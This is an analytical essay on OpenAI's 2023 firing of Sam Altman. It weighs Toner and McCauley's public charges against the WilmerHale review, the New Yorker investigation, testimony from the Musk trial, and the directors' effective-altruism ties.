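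The directors had legal advice to say little, and details might have exposed Murati. But on Friday afternoon they could have told staff, in careful language, about the GPT-4 approvals, the Startup Fund and what Altman allegedly said about McCauley, since none of these depended on Murati's evidence. By Sunday Murati was working for Altman's return, so the directors no longer had reason to stay silent to keep her as chief executive. They still had good reason to withhold her screenshots to protect her from retaliation, but that did not require withholding everything.

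It is less certain that an explanation would have kept Altman out. Murati and Sutskever knew the evidence better than anyone, and both signed the letter. Hoffman, who had called around looking for a serious offence, would not have found one in a dispute over safety approvals. Even with the best explanation, employees would have had to choose between a board most of them barely knew and a chief executive whose return would revive the share sale.

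An explanation would have had the best chance of working in the first few hours, before Thrive and Microsoft had committed themselves and while employees were still making up their minds. If even a third of the staff had not signed, Shear might have had enough people to keep OpenAI running, and the directors could have bargained from a stronger position. They might then have insisted on new directors whom Altman had not proposed, or kept him on leave until the inquiry was over. Instead they asked employees to trust their judgment without giving any reasons for it, and by Monday their signatures were almost all they had left to bargain with.

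## What reasons did they give in public afterwards, and how did OpenAI answer?

Toner and McCauley explained the firing in stages over the next ten months. At first they spoke only in general terms about trust and oversight. They made specific charges in May 2024, six months after Altman returned to OpenAI, by which time he had also rejoined the board.

### Short statements, December 2023 to April 2024

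After stepping down, Toner wrote on X that the decision to fire Altman was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company", and that the directors had not wanted to slow OpenAI's work. She wished the staff and the new directors well. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, noted that Toner did not mention Altman by name.

On 7 December Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the aim had been "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission". She said the board had fired Altman because it had lost trust in him, not because of AI safety. She would not describe the incidents behind that loss of trust, and Al-Sibai, writing in Futurism, complained that she was "still staying mum where it matters". The complaint was fair, since readers could not judge whether the board's reason was a good one without knowing what had happened.

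The next day OpenAI's new board hired WilmerHale, according to the company summary reproduced in the post *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*. Both women were witnesses until March in an inquiry they had negotiated for, so they had good reason to save the details for the investigators.

OpenAI announced on 8 March 2024 that the review had ended and that Altman would return to the board. Toner and McCauley replied in a joint statement that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation and resistance to oversight should be unacceptable", according to Axios' *Sam Altman returns to OpenAI's board* (2024). They did not name Altman, but "deception" was a much stronger word than the board's "not consistently candid". They also said they hoped the new directors would hold OpenAI "accountable to the mission".

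Altman posted his own message that evening. He wrote that when he believed a former director was harming OpenAI, he should have handled it "with more grace and care". Newser's *OpenAI Board* called the remark cryptic, but it fits Toner and her policy paper. Altman expressed regret for how he had behaved but did not say whether he had misled anyone.

In April Toner gave a talk on AI policy at the TED conference in Vancouver, one of her first public appearances since leaving the board. OODA Loop reported that she wanted AI companies to disclose what they were building, what their systems could do and how they were managing the risks. She had often lacked such information herself as a director. She also wanted outside auditors to check the companies' work, so that they "aren't just grading their own homework", and wanted companies to report accidents, as airlines do after a crash.

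### Why they said more in May

In May 2024, Leike resigned from OpenAI, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and the company disbanded the superalignment team he had led with Sutskever. Vox revealed the same month that OpenAI had required departing employees to promise not to criticise it or lose their vested shares. William Saunders, who had worked on Leike's team, later told a Senate hearing that the agreement also forbade employees to tell anyone they had signed it (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*).

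Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher, had given up his shares to stay free to speak. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, but that the clause allowing it to do so should not have existed. He said he had not known about the clause, and called this one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" while running the company (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

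The row helps explain why so few former employees had supported the directors in public, but it explains less about the directors' own silence. Fortune had reported after the firing that OpenAI's directors could not own shares. If so, Toner and McCauley had none to lose. Toner did, however, tell senators that September that she could describe events only as far as her confidentiality obligations allowed.

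The dates also suggest that the row did not prompt Toner to speak. When the podcast came out on 28 May, she wrote that she had recorded it "a few weeks ago" and that it was her first long interview since the investigation closed, so she probably recorded it before Vox published its report. The end of the investigation in March seems a more likely reason. The joint article in The Economist does mention the departure of safety staff, so the events of May at least gave the two women more to write about.

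### The argument in The Economist

In *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, Toner and McCauley (2024) began by asking whether private companies developing a revolutionary technology could serve both their shareholders and the wider world. They wrote that they had joined the board hoping that OpenAI's way of governing itself could be a "blueprint" for others. The arrangement had no precedent, but "it seemed worth trying".

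Toner and McCauley said OpenAI's structure had failed because the directors could not do their job. They said "long-standing patterns of behavior" by Altman had undermined their oversight of important decisions and internal safety protocols. According to Business Insider's *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted* (2024), senior leaders had told them of a "toxic culture of lying" and of conduct that could be "characterized as psychological abuse". Toner and McCauley stood by the firing, which they described as an attempt to rescue the structure. They thought Altman's return to the board and the loss of safety staff were bad signs for its future.

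They also objected that OpenAI had given few specifics to justify the review's conclusion and had not shown the report to employees, the press or the public. *An evaluation* points out the irony that critics had made much the same complaint about the directors' own announcement in November.

They concluded from this experience that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", and that governments therefore had to start building effective regulation immediately.

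Toner and McCauley warned that badly designed laws could burden smaller companies and so hold back "competition and innovation". They said policymakers had to act independently of the leading AI companies and watch for loopholes, rules that protect established firms from new rivals, and regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulators. Business Insider compared this warning with a new AI safety advisory board at the Department of Homeland Security, whose 22 members included Altman and the chief executives of Nvidia and Alphabet.

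### The charges on the podcast

Toner's interview on *The TED AI Show*, released two days later, was mostly about AI policy, but in it she gave the first detailed list of charges that any of the four directors had made under their own name.

| Toner's charge | Public before May 2024? | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Altman did not tell the board about ChatGPT before its launch. | No | Altman said it was a low-key research release, and that he had discussed a wider release plan with the board. |
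| He did not tell the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while claiming to have no financial interest in OpenAI. | The ownership was public, but the claim that he hid it from the board was new. | OpenAI had said that it used his name to start quickly, and that he had no financial interest in the fund. |
| He gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes on several occasions. | No | None specific to this charge |
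| He lied to other directors to get Toner removed. | Yes, from unnamed sources | Altman said he "very significantly" disagreed with her recollection of events. |
| Two executives told the board they could not trust him, spoke of "psychological abuse" and sent screenshots. | In part. The New York Times had reported complaints by Murati and Sutskever. | Their lawyers had denied that either approached the board to have him fired. |
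| Employees were afraid to oppose him because he had retaliated against critics. | Little reported, according to Toner | None specific to this charge |
| Y Combinator had fired him. | Yes | Its co-founder Paul Graham denied it. |
| Managers at Loopt, his first company, twice asked its board to fire him. | Yes, from unnamed sources | Loopt's board had kept him. |

Toner's language was more careful than the headlines. She accused Altman of withholding information about ChatGPT and the fund, and of giving inaccurate information about safety. Among her examples from OpenAI, she used the word "lying" for what he told directors about her board seat and for what the executives' screenshots showed.

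Toner was less careful about the fund. *An evaluation* found no public statement in which Altman claimed to have no financial interest in OpenAI. The closest was his remark to a Senate committee in 2023 that he had "no equity in OpenAI", which was true. Toner may have been thinking of what he told the board in private, but she did not say so. By the time of the podcast, the dispute was only about the past, because OpenAI had ended his ownership of the fund in April, as Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* noted.

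Toner's claim that Altman had been fired from Y Combinator was a mistake, or at best an overstatement. Graham had told the Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that it would be wrong to say "fired", and Toner could have found this before repeating the claim as fact. Neither she nor McCauley had any firsthand knowledge of Altman's earlier jobs. By including those jobs in her list, Toner gave his supporters something easy to refute.

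Toner's account of what the executives told the board has held up better than their denials. Sutskever's lawyer called the claim that Sutskever had approached the board "categorically false", which is hard to reconcile with Sutskever's 2025 testimony about his memos and his wish to see Altman gone. Murati told staff that she had only answered directors' questions, and that Altman had already heard the feedback she gave them. Toner said that the two executives had "since tried to minimize what they told us".

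To explain the employees' letter, Toner also said staff had heard early on of only two possible outcomes. Either Altman would return at once, with a new board of his choosing and no accountability, or the company would be destroyed. In her view, neither happened. *An evaluation* replies that the company's destruction was a real possibility mainly because so many employees were threatening to leave. Both points can be right, since fear of a collapse led people to sign and their signatures made a collapse more likely.

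### The reply from Taylor and Summers

Taylor first answered the podcast in a statement, saying he was "disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues". He cited the WilmerHale review and said more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return. He and Summers then wrote a longer reply in The Economist.

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers wrote that they did "not accept the claims" Toner and McCauley had made about events at OpenAI. They said their first step as directors was to commission an outside review, and that they chaired the committee overseeing it. The law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to Taylor and Summers, Toner and McCauley both gave "ample input", which the committee considered carefully.

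According to Taylor and Summers, the review rejected the idea that any AI safety concern had made it necessary to replace Altman. It found that the old board's decision had not arisen from worries about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or the company's statements to investors, customers and business partners. In six months of almost daily contact, they themselves had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" and collegial with his managers. They regretted that Toner kept returning to matters the review had covered "rather than moving forward". On ChatGPT, they replied that it was a research project built on an older model.

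Taylor and Summers denied the claims in general and answered only one specifically, without disputing that the board heard nothing beforehand. They did not say whether Altman had given the old board false information about safety approvals, hidden his ownership of the fund or misrepresented McCauley's opinion of Toner. They also did not say whether executives had complained of lying and psychological abuse.

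Taylor and Summers's point about safety partly answered a claim the directors had not made. Toner had said in December that the decision was about trust. But the article in The Economist had mentioned safety protocols, and a reader could have concluded that the board had fired Altman over a dangerous product, so they were entitled to correct that impression.

The review also supported the directors in ways that weaken the general denial. According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale found a "breakdown in trust" between Altman and the old board, and concluded that the November announcement had "accurately recounted" the board's decision and reasons. It also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", which leaves open whether they chose well.

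The six months of good experience are relevant to whether OpenAI should have kept Altman, but they are weak evidence about his conduct in 2022 and 2023, when neither man was on the board. Altman also had a strong incentive to be open with new directors who were overseeing an investigation into him.

Unlike outside critics, Taylor and Summers knew what the investigators had found. *An evaluation* argues that they would have dismissed Altman if the findings had been egregious. That would be more persuasive if dismissing him had been practical. The company had nearly lost most of its staff when the previous board fired him, so the new directors might have kept him even if they believed much of what Toner and McCauley said. They had also publicly endorsed him in March, so in May they were defending their own decision as well as him.

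### Toner before the Senate

On 17 September 2024 Toner testified under oath to a Senate subcommittee, alongside Saunders and two other witnesses who had worked at technology companies. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (Toner, 2024), she wrote that she had learned from OpenAI "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". She argued that companies were trying to build AI as capable as people without agreed methods for measuring its risks. Launch dates sometimes determined how much safety work they did, she wrote, an approach she asked senators to imagine applying to rocket launches.

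Senator Richard Blumenthal asked Toner what she had in mind about the guardrails, and she gave two examples that were already public. The first was Microsoft's unapproved release of GPT-4 in India, which she said had reached tens of thousands of users. The second was from May 2024, after she had left the board, when OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before a Google event that it knew might overshadow the launch. People inside OpenAI had since raised concerns that the company had not fully kept its safety commitments.

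Senator Josh Hawley then asked about Toner's podcast claim that Altman had given the board inaccurate information on safety. She described the panel and Microsoft's breach again, but did not identify any false statement by Altman. Hawley read out Altman's earlier assurance to the Senate that OpenAI tested its systems extensively before release, and asked whether it was accurate. Toner said it was "possible to characterize the company's activities accurately that way", and that the question was how much testing was enough and who decided. Asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public, she said it depended on how fast its research progressed.

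These answers were much milder than Toner's comments on the podcast. She withdrew nothing, and confidentiality may have kept her from naming the GPT-4 features. But she declined to tell Hawley that Altman had misled the Senate, as a hostile witness could easily have done, and this makes her more credible on the charges she did press.

### Did Toner and McCauley give the same account?

McCauley and Toner both signed the March statement and the article in The Economist, but Toner gave the interviews and the testimony. McCauley's own account is easier to see in her later deposition, though it is not fully separate from the joint one. She testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about OpenAI's structure when she joined, the same phrase the article had used.

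Toner's and McCauley's accounts differ mainly in emphasis, and none of the differences makes either account false. Toner's public charges were mostly about information that did not reach the board and threats to the board's independence. McCauley put more weight on the crises Altman caused among his managers and on others beginning to copy his dishonesty. Toner's list on the podcast included the Startup Fund, which was not among the six incidents that a lawyer took McCauley through. Toner told the Senate that the release in India was Microsoft's breach of the rules, while McCauley counted Altman's failure to tell the board about it as a reason for firing him.

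### From one company to a general rule

Toner and McCauley's article in The Economist drew a conclusion about the whole industry from a single case. They justified this by claiming that if any company could have governed itself safely, "it would have been OpenAI". If that is true, companies with weaker safeguards are unlikely to govern themselves safely.

OpenAI was a strong candidate on paper, since a charity could dismiss its chief executive whatever the investors thought. But its six-member board depended on the chief executive for information, its employees were about to sell shares, and its main investor also supplied its computers. Another company could avoid some of these weaknesses. *An evaluation* also argues that the directors did have the power to fire Altman and lost because they failed to persuade staff and investors, which would make the failure partly their own. It considers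 the need to persuade them a normal constraint on any board.

The argument that profit was to blame also has a gap. Most of the charges against Altman are about deception, and someone can deceive the board of a charity that has no investors. If he was the problem, OpenAI needed a different chief executive and perhaps nothing more. The argument is much stronger for his return, because the share sale and Microsoft's job offers gave employees strong financial reasons to support him. The two examples Toner gave the Senate also support it, since both involved a company hurrying to release a product.

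Other people reached a similar conclusion without relying on the directors' charges. Eleven days after the firing, Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2023) argued in *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation* that a society wanting to slow the spread of AI would need government regulation. A later Lawfare article described the doubts of the corporate-law scholar Roberto Tallarita, who thinks special governance structures are unlikely to restrain the profit motive. He argues that a company's internal safeguards will not survive unless its basic structure includes some power that can counterbalance the chief executive. His argument does not rest on one bad experience, but it leaves open that a company could build such a counterweight.

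David Evan Harris, another witness at the Senate hearing, gave an example from social media. In 2018 Facebook, where he worked, chose to show people fewer viral videos. TikTok took the audience, and Facebook and Instagram ended up promoting similar videos to win it back. This is only one anecdote, but it illustrates how a company can lose users to a competitor when it voluntarily restrains itself, even if nobody deceives its board.

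Toner and McCauley wrote that self-governance could not "reliably" withstand profit incentives. Their evidence supports this modest claim, because one failure in a favourable case is good evidence that a safeguard is unreliable. But it does not show that governments would do better. Officials would also depend on companies for information, much as the directors had depended on Altman.

Toner's proposals to the Senate addressed that problem. She wanted developers to disclose their testing, risk management and accidents, and a federal authority to license independent auditors. She also asked for more technical staff in government, public research into measuring AI, clearer legal liability and stronger protection for whistleblowers. She told the senators it was unclear whether existing whistleblower protections applied, because many of the practices that concerned her were not illegal.

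## Has later evidence borne out their account?

When Toner and McCauley argued with OpenAI's new directors in 2024, readers had little evidence to check either side's claims, although the WilmerHale review had ended that March. They have much more now. The New Yorker published a long investigation in April 2026, and the Musk trial, which began later that month, put many of the people involved under oath. The evidence now available supports Toner and McCauley's claims that senior executives distrusted Altman and that the board often got late or false information about important matters. It is much weaker on whether he meant to deceive anyone.

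### The WilmerHale review

The directors who left in November 2023 had made an inquiry a condition of leaving. A special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December, and the firm finished three months later. According to OpenAI, the firm reviewed Altman's firing and the removal of Altman and Brockman from the board. It also reviewed management and governance problems that people had raised with the old directors, and others that it found itself.

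That remit was wide enough to cover most of Toner and McCauley's complaints, but OpenAI did not list the problems the firm examined. Outsiders therefore can't tell what the lawyers concluded about the GPT-4 approvals, the Startup Fund or Altman's alleged statement about McCauley, or whether they looked into all three.

In its published findings, WilmerHale criticised the directors for rushing the decision, giving important stakeholders no notice, making no full inquiry and allowing Altman no chance to respond. It found that they had expected his removal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. Sutskever, who had already called the process rushed, told the jury in 2026 that the board had also accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. The later evidence on procedure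 therefore supports the review and counts against Toner and McCauley.

WilmerHale's best-known finding is that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, so its position was that they were allowed to fire him but did not have to. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) omits this distinction, though the article's first sentence is more precise, referring only to wrongdoing that would have required dismissal.

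The lawyers' conclusion that Altman's conduct didn't require dismissal doesn't show that they found no lies, because OpenAI didn't explain what standard they had applied. Directors who have caught a chief executive in a lie might still decide to warn him, or keep him because losing him would do more damage. The summary described a loss of trust without saying who was to blame for it. Taylor was just as neutral when he told reporters that the breakdown was "between the prior board, and Sam and Greg", as Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* reported. The findings would fit whether Altman had lied to the directors or they had misjudged him.

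The new board controlled the inquiry and what the public learned from it. Altman had proposed Taylor and Summers as directors while negotiating his return, and Microsoft had influence too. Nadella testified that he and his colleagues discussed 14 possible directors, at least two of whom the Microsoft group vetoed and one of whom later joined. He described this input as suggestions. Altman was running the company when employees spoke to the lawyers. OpenAI announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline only after the review ended, in the same statement that announced Altman's return to the board.

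This does not show that the lawyers did poor work, and a large law firm would risk its reputation by overlooking serious misconduct. OpenAI wrote that the committee had given WilmerHale all the resources and authority it needed, and that many employees and former directors had cooperated. Taylor and Summers defended the review on similar grounds. The firm interviewed Sutskever, among others. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever in his deposition whether he had any reason to question the investigation's integrity, Sutskever said he had been "too removed" from it to judge (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*).

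OpenAI published only a summary of the review, a few hundred words long, which refers to several briefings for the committee but not to a written report. It had good reason to leave out some details, because colleagues could easily have recognised Murati and others from their complaints. But it could have said which allegations the lawyers had confirmed without naming anyone who made them. It didn't, so the review cannot settle any of Toner and McCauley's specific charges.

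D'Angelo's position complicates Toner and McCauley's account. He had voted to fire Altman, and he was still a director in March 2024 when Taylor announced that the board had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. By then D'Angelo knew the original evidence and the lawyers' findings. He may have come to think the accusations were weaker than they had seemed, or he may have still believed them but thought a second firing would destroy the company. He is not known to have explained which.

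### The New Yorker investigation

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews, according to The Trichordist's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*. In their article, which Klonick put at 16,000 words when she interviewed them for a podcast (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026), they wrote that the internal memos they had seen amounted to "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

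Sutskever wrote his memos before the firing, so Toner and McCauley did not invent the executives' complaints afterward to justify a decision that had gone badly.

The reporters also had memos by Dario Amodei, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021, so he presumably wrote them before Toner joined the board that September. They cannot have relied on the screenshots Murati later gave Sutskever. Similar complaints from different people in different years are harder to attribute to a single quarrel. But Amodei is not neutral either, since he runs a competitor and once wanted to take over OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired.

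The interviews are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Few of those 100 people can have been present when Altman spoke to the board, and some were giving opinions about his character. The Ringer's *Do You Always Tell the Truth?* (2026) quotes one unnamed Microsoft executive from the article, who saw a "small but real chance" that people would eventually remember Altman as a fraudster on the scale of Bernie Madoff. That guess about the future isn't evidence of anything he told the directors.

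Paul Graham, the Y Combinator co-founder, responded to this kind of criticism in late April. He posted that Altman was "not qualitatively different from other powerful people" in Silicon Valley, and that he did not think Altman was less honest than Musk. The defence is lukewarm, but Graham's comparison raises a real difficulty. Two good reporters who spent months asking about almost any famous chief executive would collect plenty of complaints, and nobody has investigated Altman's peers in the same way.

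Farrow and Marantz found no single decisive piece of evidence, even though sources had had more than two years to come forward. That makes it less likely that the directors were hiding a much worse offence, which many people suspected in November 2023. It also fits what Toner and McCauley have always said, that they acted on a pattern of behaviour. The article won't persuade readers who think only a grave offence could justify the firing.

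The law firm WilmerHale had OpenAI's cooperation but published almost nothing about particular incidents. The New Yorker described many incidents, but some of its sources were anonymous and none spoke to its reporters under oath.

### How the firing came into Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) summarised it. He had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. He argued that the money was meant for a charity and that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by turning it into a business. He wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay the charity about $150 billion, and he wanted the company's restructuring reversed and both men removed. OpenAI replied that he was trying to damage a competitor of his own AI company, xAI.

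The firing was not one of Musk's legal claims. At Sutskever's deposition, his lawyer objected several times that questions about it were a waste of time. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy replied that a magistrate judge had ruled the events of November 2023 relevant. Both sides therefore questioned witnesses about those events, and OpenAI used its questions to show how little the directors had checked.

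For Musk, the firing helped show that the charity no longer controlled the business. The Mendocino Voice reported that McCauley testified to growing doubts about whether the board had meaningful oversight of the for-profit company as "the stakes" for AI safety were rising. Musk's lawyers could argue that the charity had only formal control if its directors could not get reliable information from the chief executive or make his dismissal last.

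The directors' depositions were probably more useful to Musk for attacking Altman's credibility. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said during the trial that it "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026). Nearly all the potential jurors had strong opinions about Musk, but few knew anything about Altman. Many of them first heard him described in detail by people who had worked with him and stopped trusting him.

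Musk therefore gained most from Toner and McCauley's testimony. Neither woman was a party to the case, though both had reputations to defend. The jury saw only video extracts from their depositions, so it could not see them answer questions about what other witnesses had said in court.

### What the witnesses said about Altman's honesty

Toner testified that the pattern behind the firing concerned Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). The Ringer reported that she also said he often steered people by attributing opinions to colleagues that they had not expressed. This fits McCauley's account of what he did to her when he was trying to remove Toner. McCauley spoke of a "toxic culture of lying", a phrase she and Toner had already used in their article in The Economist.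 Murati testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth.

Sutskever testified in person and stood by his memo. He said he had supported the firing because OpenAI could not reach "any grand goal" if its executives did not have correct information. His OpenAI shares were by then worth about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), and a victory for Musk might have cost him a good part of that. He could hardly have taken back what he had already written in 2023 and sworn in 2025. Still, witnesses rarely give such damaging testimony about the head of a company in which they have so much money.

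Under cross-examination, Altman first said he believed he was completely trustworthy, then changed his answer to yes. When Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked if he always told the truth, Altman said he was sure there was "some time in my life when I have not". He denied lying to advance his business interests. Molo cited seven former OpenAI officials who had called Altman untrustworthy, DW reported, and kept giving examples until the judge told him he had made his point. Molo also tried to bring up the New Yorker article, according to Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court*.

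OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt called this character assassination, with some reason. Nobody can honestly claim to have always told the truth, and a long list of people who distrust Altman shows his reputation but not what he did. Altman's answers about the safety approvals and the Startup Fund were more useful, but they concerned his intentions and earnings and did not contradict the directors' account of what he had told them.

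Nadella explained the firing differently. He thought there might have been some "jealousies" or poor communication, and called the episode "amateur city", Courthouse News reported. He had asked the directors which incidents were behind the phrase "not consistently candid" but got no details, according to the CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*.

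His complaint about the silence is justified, but he was only guessing about jealousy. He had no inside knowledge of the board's discussions, and his company was a defendant and OpenAI's largest backer. The guess fits Sutskever better than Toner and McCauley. Sutskever had a grievance about who directed OpenAI's research, while they had no jobs at OpenAI and no obvious rivalry with Altman. By November, Toner did have a personal reason other than jealousy to resent Altman, because he was trying to remove her.

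Taylor also testified for the defence. In response to Musk's claim that he had looted a charity, Altman told the jury that Taylor had just described how OpenAI had created one of the largest charities in the world. This has no bearing on whether Altman was honest with the board before Taylor joined it. Taylor's fullest defence of Altman's candour is still the one he and Summers published in 2024.

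### The verdict

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors unanimously rejected Musk's claims after less than two hours, Michigan Public (2026) reported. They found that he had sued after the three-year time limit and did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises as a charity, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

The jury was advisory, so its verdict did not bind the judge. She accepted it, saying there was so much evidence for the finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, though the judge suggested that this would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact.

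Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jurors did not decide whether Microsoft had helped the other defendants breach a charitable trust, or consider OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself behaved badly by trying to hire its staff for a rival.

The result has no bearing on whether the directors were right to fire Altman. Musk sued in 2024, so with a three-year limit the deciding question was about events up to 2021, two years before the firing. Jurors could have found that Musk sued too late whether or not they believed Toner's and McCauley's testimony. Even a decision on the merits would have been about the use of a charity's assets, without requiring the jury to decide whether Altman misled his board.

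Musk lost, but the trial produced sworn testimony and made internal messages public. Both would help in judging the firing whoever had won.

### How independent were the witnesses?

Several of Altman's accusers learned what they know from one another. Murati gave Sutskever most or all of the screenshots he put in his memos, which helped persuade the directors. The New Yorker's reporters later read the memos, and Molo then questioned witnesses about them. The same story can therefore appear in a memo, a magazine and a courtroom even if Murati is its only source.

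Sutskever and Murati were also closer than his deposition suggested. Reuters reported that he told the jury he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time". If his recollection is right, these discussions began well before the board acted, and she may have chosen what to show him with Altman's removal in mind. Their accounts of the same incident should count as independent only if each of them saw it.

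Toner's and McCauley's accounts are not independent of each other either. They sat through the same meetings, wrote to the press together and have had years to compare memories. Their agreement supports their account of events that each saw for herself, such as a board meeting, but adds little when both are repeating what an executive told them.

The best support comes from people who had no part in the decision. Campbell and Hilton, who were not on the board, confirmed the early release in India. Leike complained about the company's priorities in an email months before the firing. Kwon's puzzled Slack message about GPT-4 Turbo is especially useful because he wrote it at the time and was not trying to build a case against Altman. Zilis, who backs up the complaint about ChatGPT, was close to Musk, but she had left the board before the firing and so had no vote of her own to justify.

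Murati testified that she supported Altman's return because she thought the company was in serious danger of collapsing, according to Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*, and Sutskever gave much the same reason. Her support therefore does not necessarily undermine what she had said about him. Both repeated their criticisms under oath years later, when it would have been easier to say they had been mistaken.

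Gonzalez Rogers told the jurors that if they disbelieved one thing a witness said, they could reject all of the testimony or only that part. The second approach suits Toner, because her mistake about Y Combinator is a reason to be careful with her secondhand claims but does little to weaken her account of records she asked for and read herself.

The table applies this approach to Toner and McCauley's main claims. It counts the safety panel's records as documents, although the public knows about them mainly from testimony and reporting.

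| Claim | Support from others | What is disputed or unknown | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior executives told the board that Altman was dishonest. | Sutskever's memos, and sworn testimony from him and Murati | Altman rejects the description of him as dishonest. | Corroborated by documents and witnesses |
| Altman gave the board false information about approvals for GPT-4 features. | The safety panel's records | Altman says there were misunderstandings and that he did not mean to deceive. | Corroborated by documents, except on intent |
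| Altman misreported legal advice about GPT-4 Turbo. | Kwon's Slack message and Murati's testimony | He may have misunderstood the lawyers. | Corroborated by a document and a witness, except on intent |
| The board did not hear about ChatGPT before its launch. | Zilis's testimony | OpenAI says it was a minor research release. | Corroborated by another witness |
| Altman did not tell the board that he owned the Startup Fund. | The ownership was public, and Altman confirms that he controlled the fund. | He says he made no money from it. | Ownership confirmed; his silence rests mainly on the directors' word |
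| Altman did not tell the board about the early release in India. | Campbell and Hilton confirm the release. | Nobody has shown that he knew about it at the time. | Release corroborated; his silence rests mainly on the directors' word |
| Altman obstructed the search for independent directors. | Hagey's reporting describes a similar struggle. | He may have had good reasons to prefer business experience. | Rests largely on the two women |
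| Altman told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner to leave. | An unnamed source gave The New Yorker a similar account in 2023. | Altman denies trying to manipulate the board. | Disputed |
| Employees feared retaliation if they opposed Altman. | Murati's account of how he responded to her criticism | One executive's experience may not be typical. | Partly corroborated by another witness |
| Y Combinator fired Altman. | A secondhand story in Sutskever's memo | Altman and Graham both deny it. | Disputed, and probably wrong as Toner put it |

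## Does effective altruism explain the firing?

Toner and McCauley both had close ties to effective altruism, and one of OpenAI's board seats had gone to the head of an EA-linked grantmaker. In November 2023 many people explained the firing as an effective-altruist plot, in which the two women removed Altman to slow down the advanced AI their movement feared. But they had only half of the four votes needed, and neither Sutskever nor D'Angelo, who cast the other two, was known as an effective altruist.

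### The grant, the seat and the charities

In March 2017, when OpenAI was still only a charity, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended giving it $30 million, at $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI had asked only about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this larger grant in response. As part of the arrangement, Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversaw its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, early study of the policy problems AI might cause, and high-quality basic research.

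Open Philanthropy said openly that it cared more about the partnership than about what the money would buy. It thought that AI that could transform society might arrive within 20 years, and that if it did, OpenAI was fairly likely to have far more influence on the outcome than any group that only studied the risks. Nobody could plan for events a decade away, so being close to such an organisation seemed more useful than funding any single line of research. It considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two organisations that best fitted this reasoning.

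Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Toner had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy. In January 2019 the grantmaker gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to launch CSET, and in explaining the grant it described her as a former employee and a member of the founding team. Open Philanthropy later gave another $42 million, which CSET said brought its total funding to more than $100 million. Most of the funding for CSET, Toner's employer, therefore came from the organisation that had paid for closer involvement with OpenAI. She took Karnofsky's place on OpenAI's board in September 2021.

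These payments do not fit the idea of a single campaign to hold AI back. Open Philanthropy worried, when it explained the CSET grant, that heavy government regulation of AI could be premature and harmful, and that CSET might accidentally encourage it.

McCauley's clearest tie to effective altruism was Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that host and sponsor projects including the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. She became a trustee of the British charity in 2021 and was still one when she voted to fire Altman. A February 2024 announcement, *Upcoming changes to the EV US and EV UK leadership teams*, said she had wanted to leave about a year earlier but had stayed to help the charity through the aftermath of FTX's collapse. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, who had professed devotion to effective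 altruism. McCauley left the board soon after the announcement.

Toner and McCauley also knew each other through GovAI, a research organisation that began at Oxford and studies how to govern AI. Toner was affiliated with it while she lived in Beijing, and both later advised it. By 2026 GovAI listed them among its four directors.

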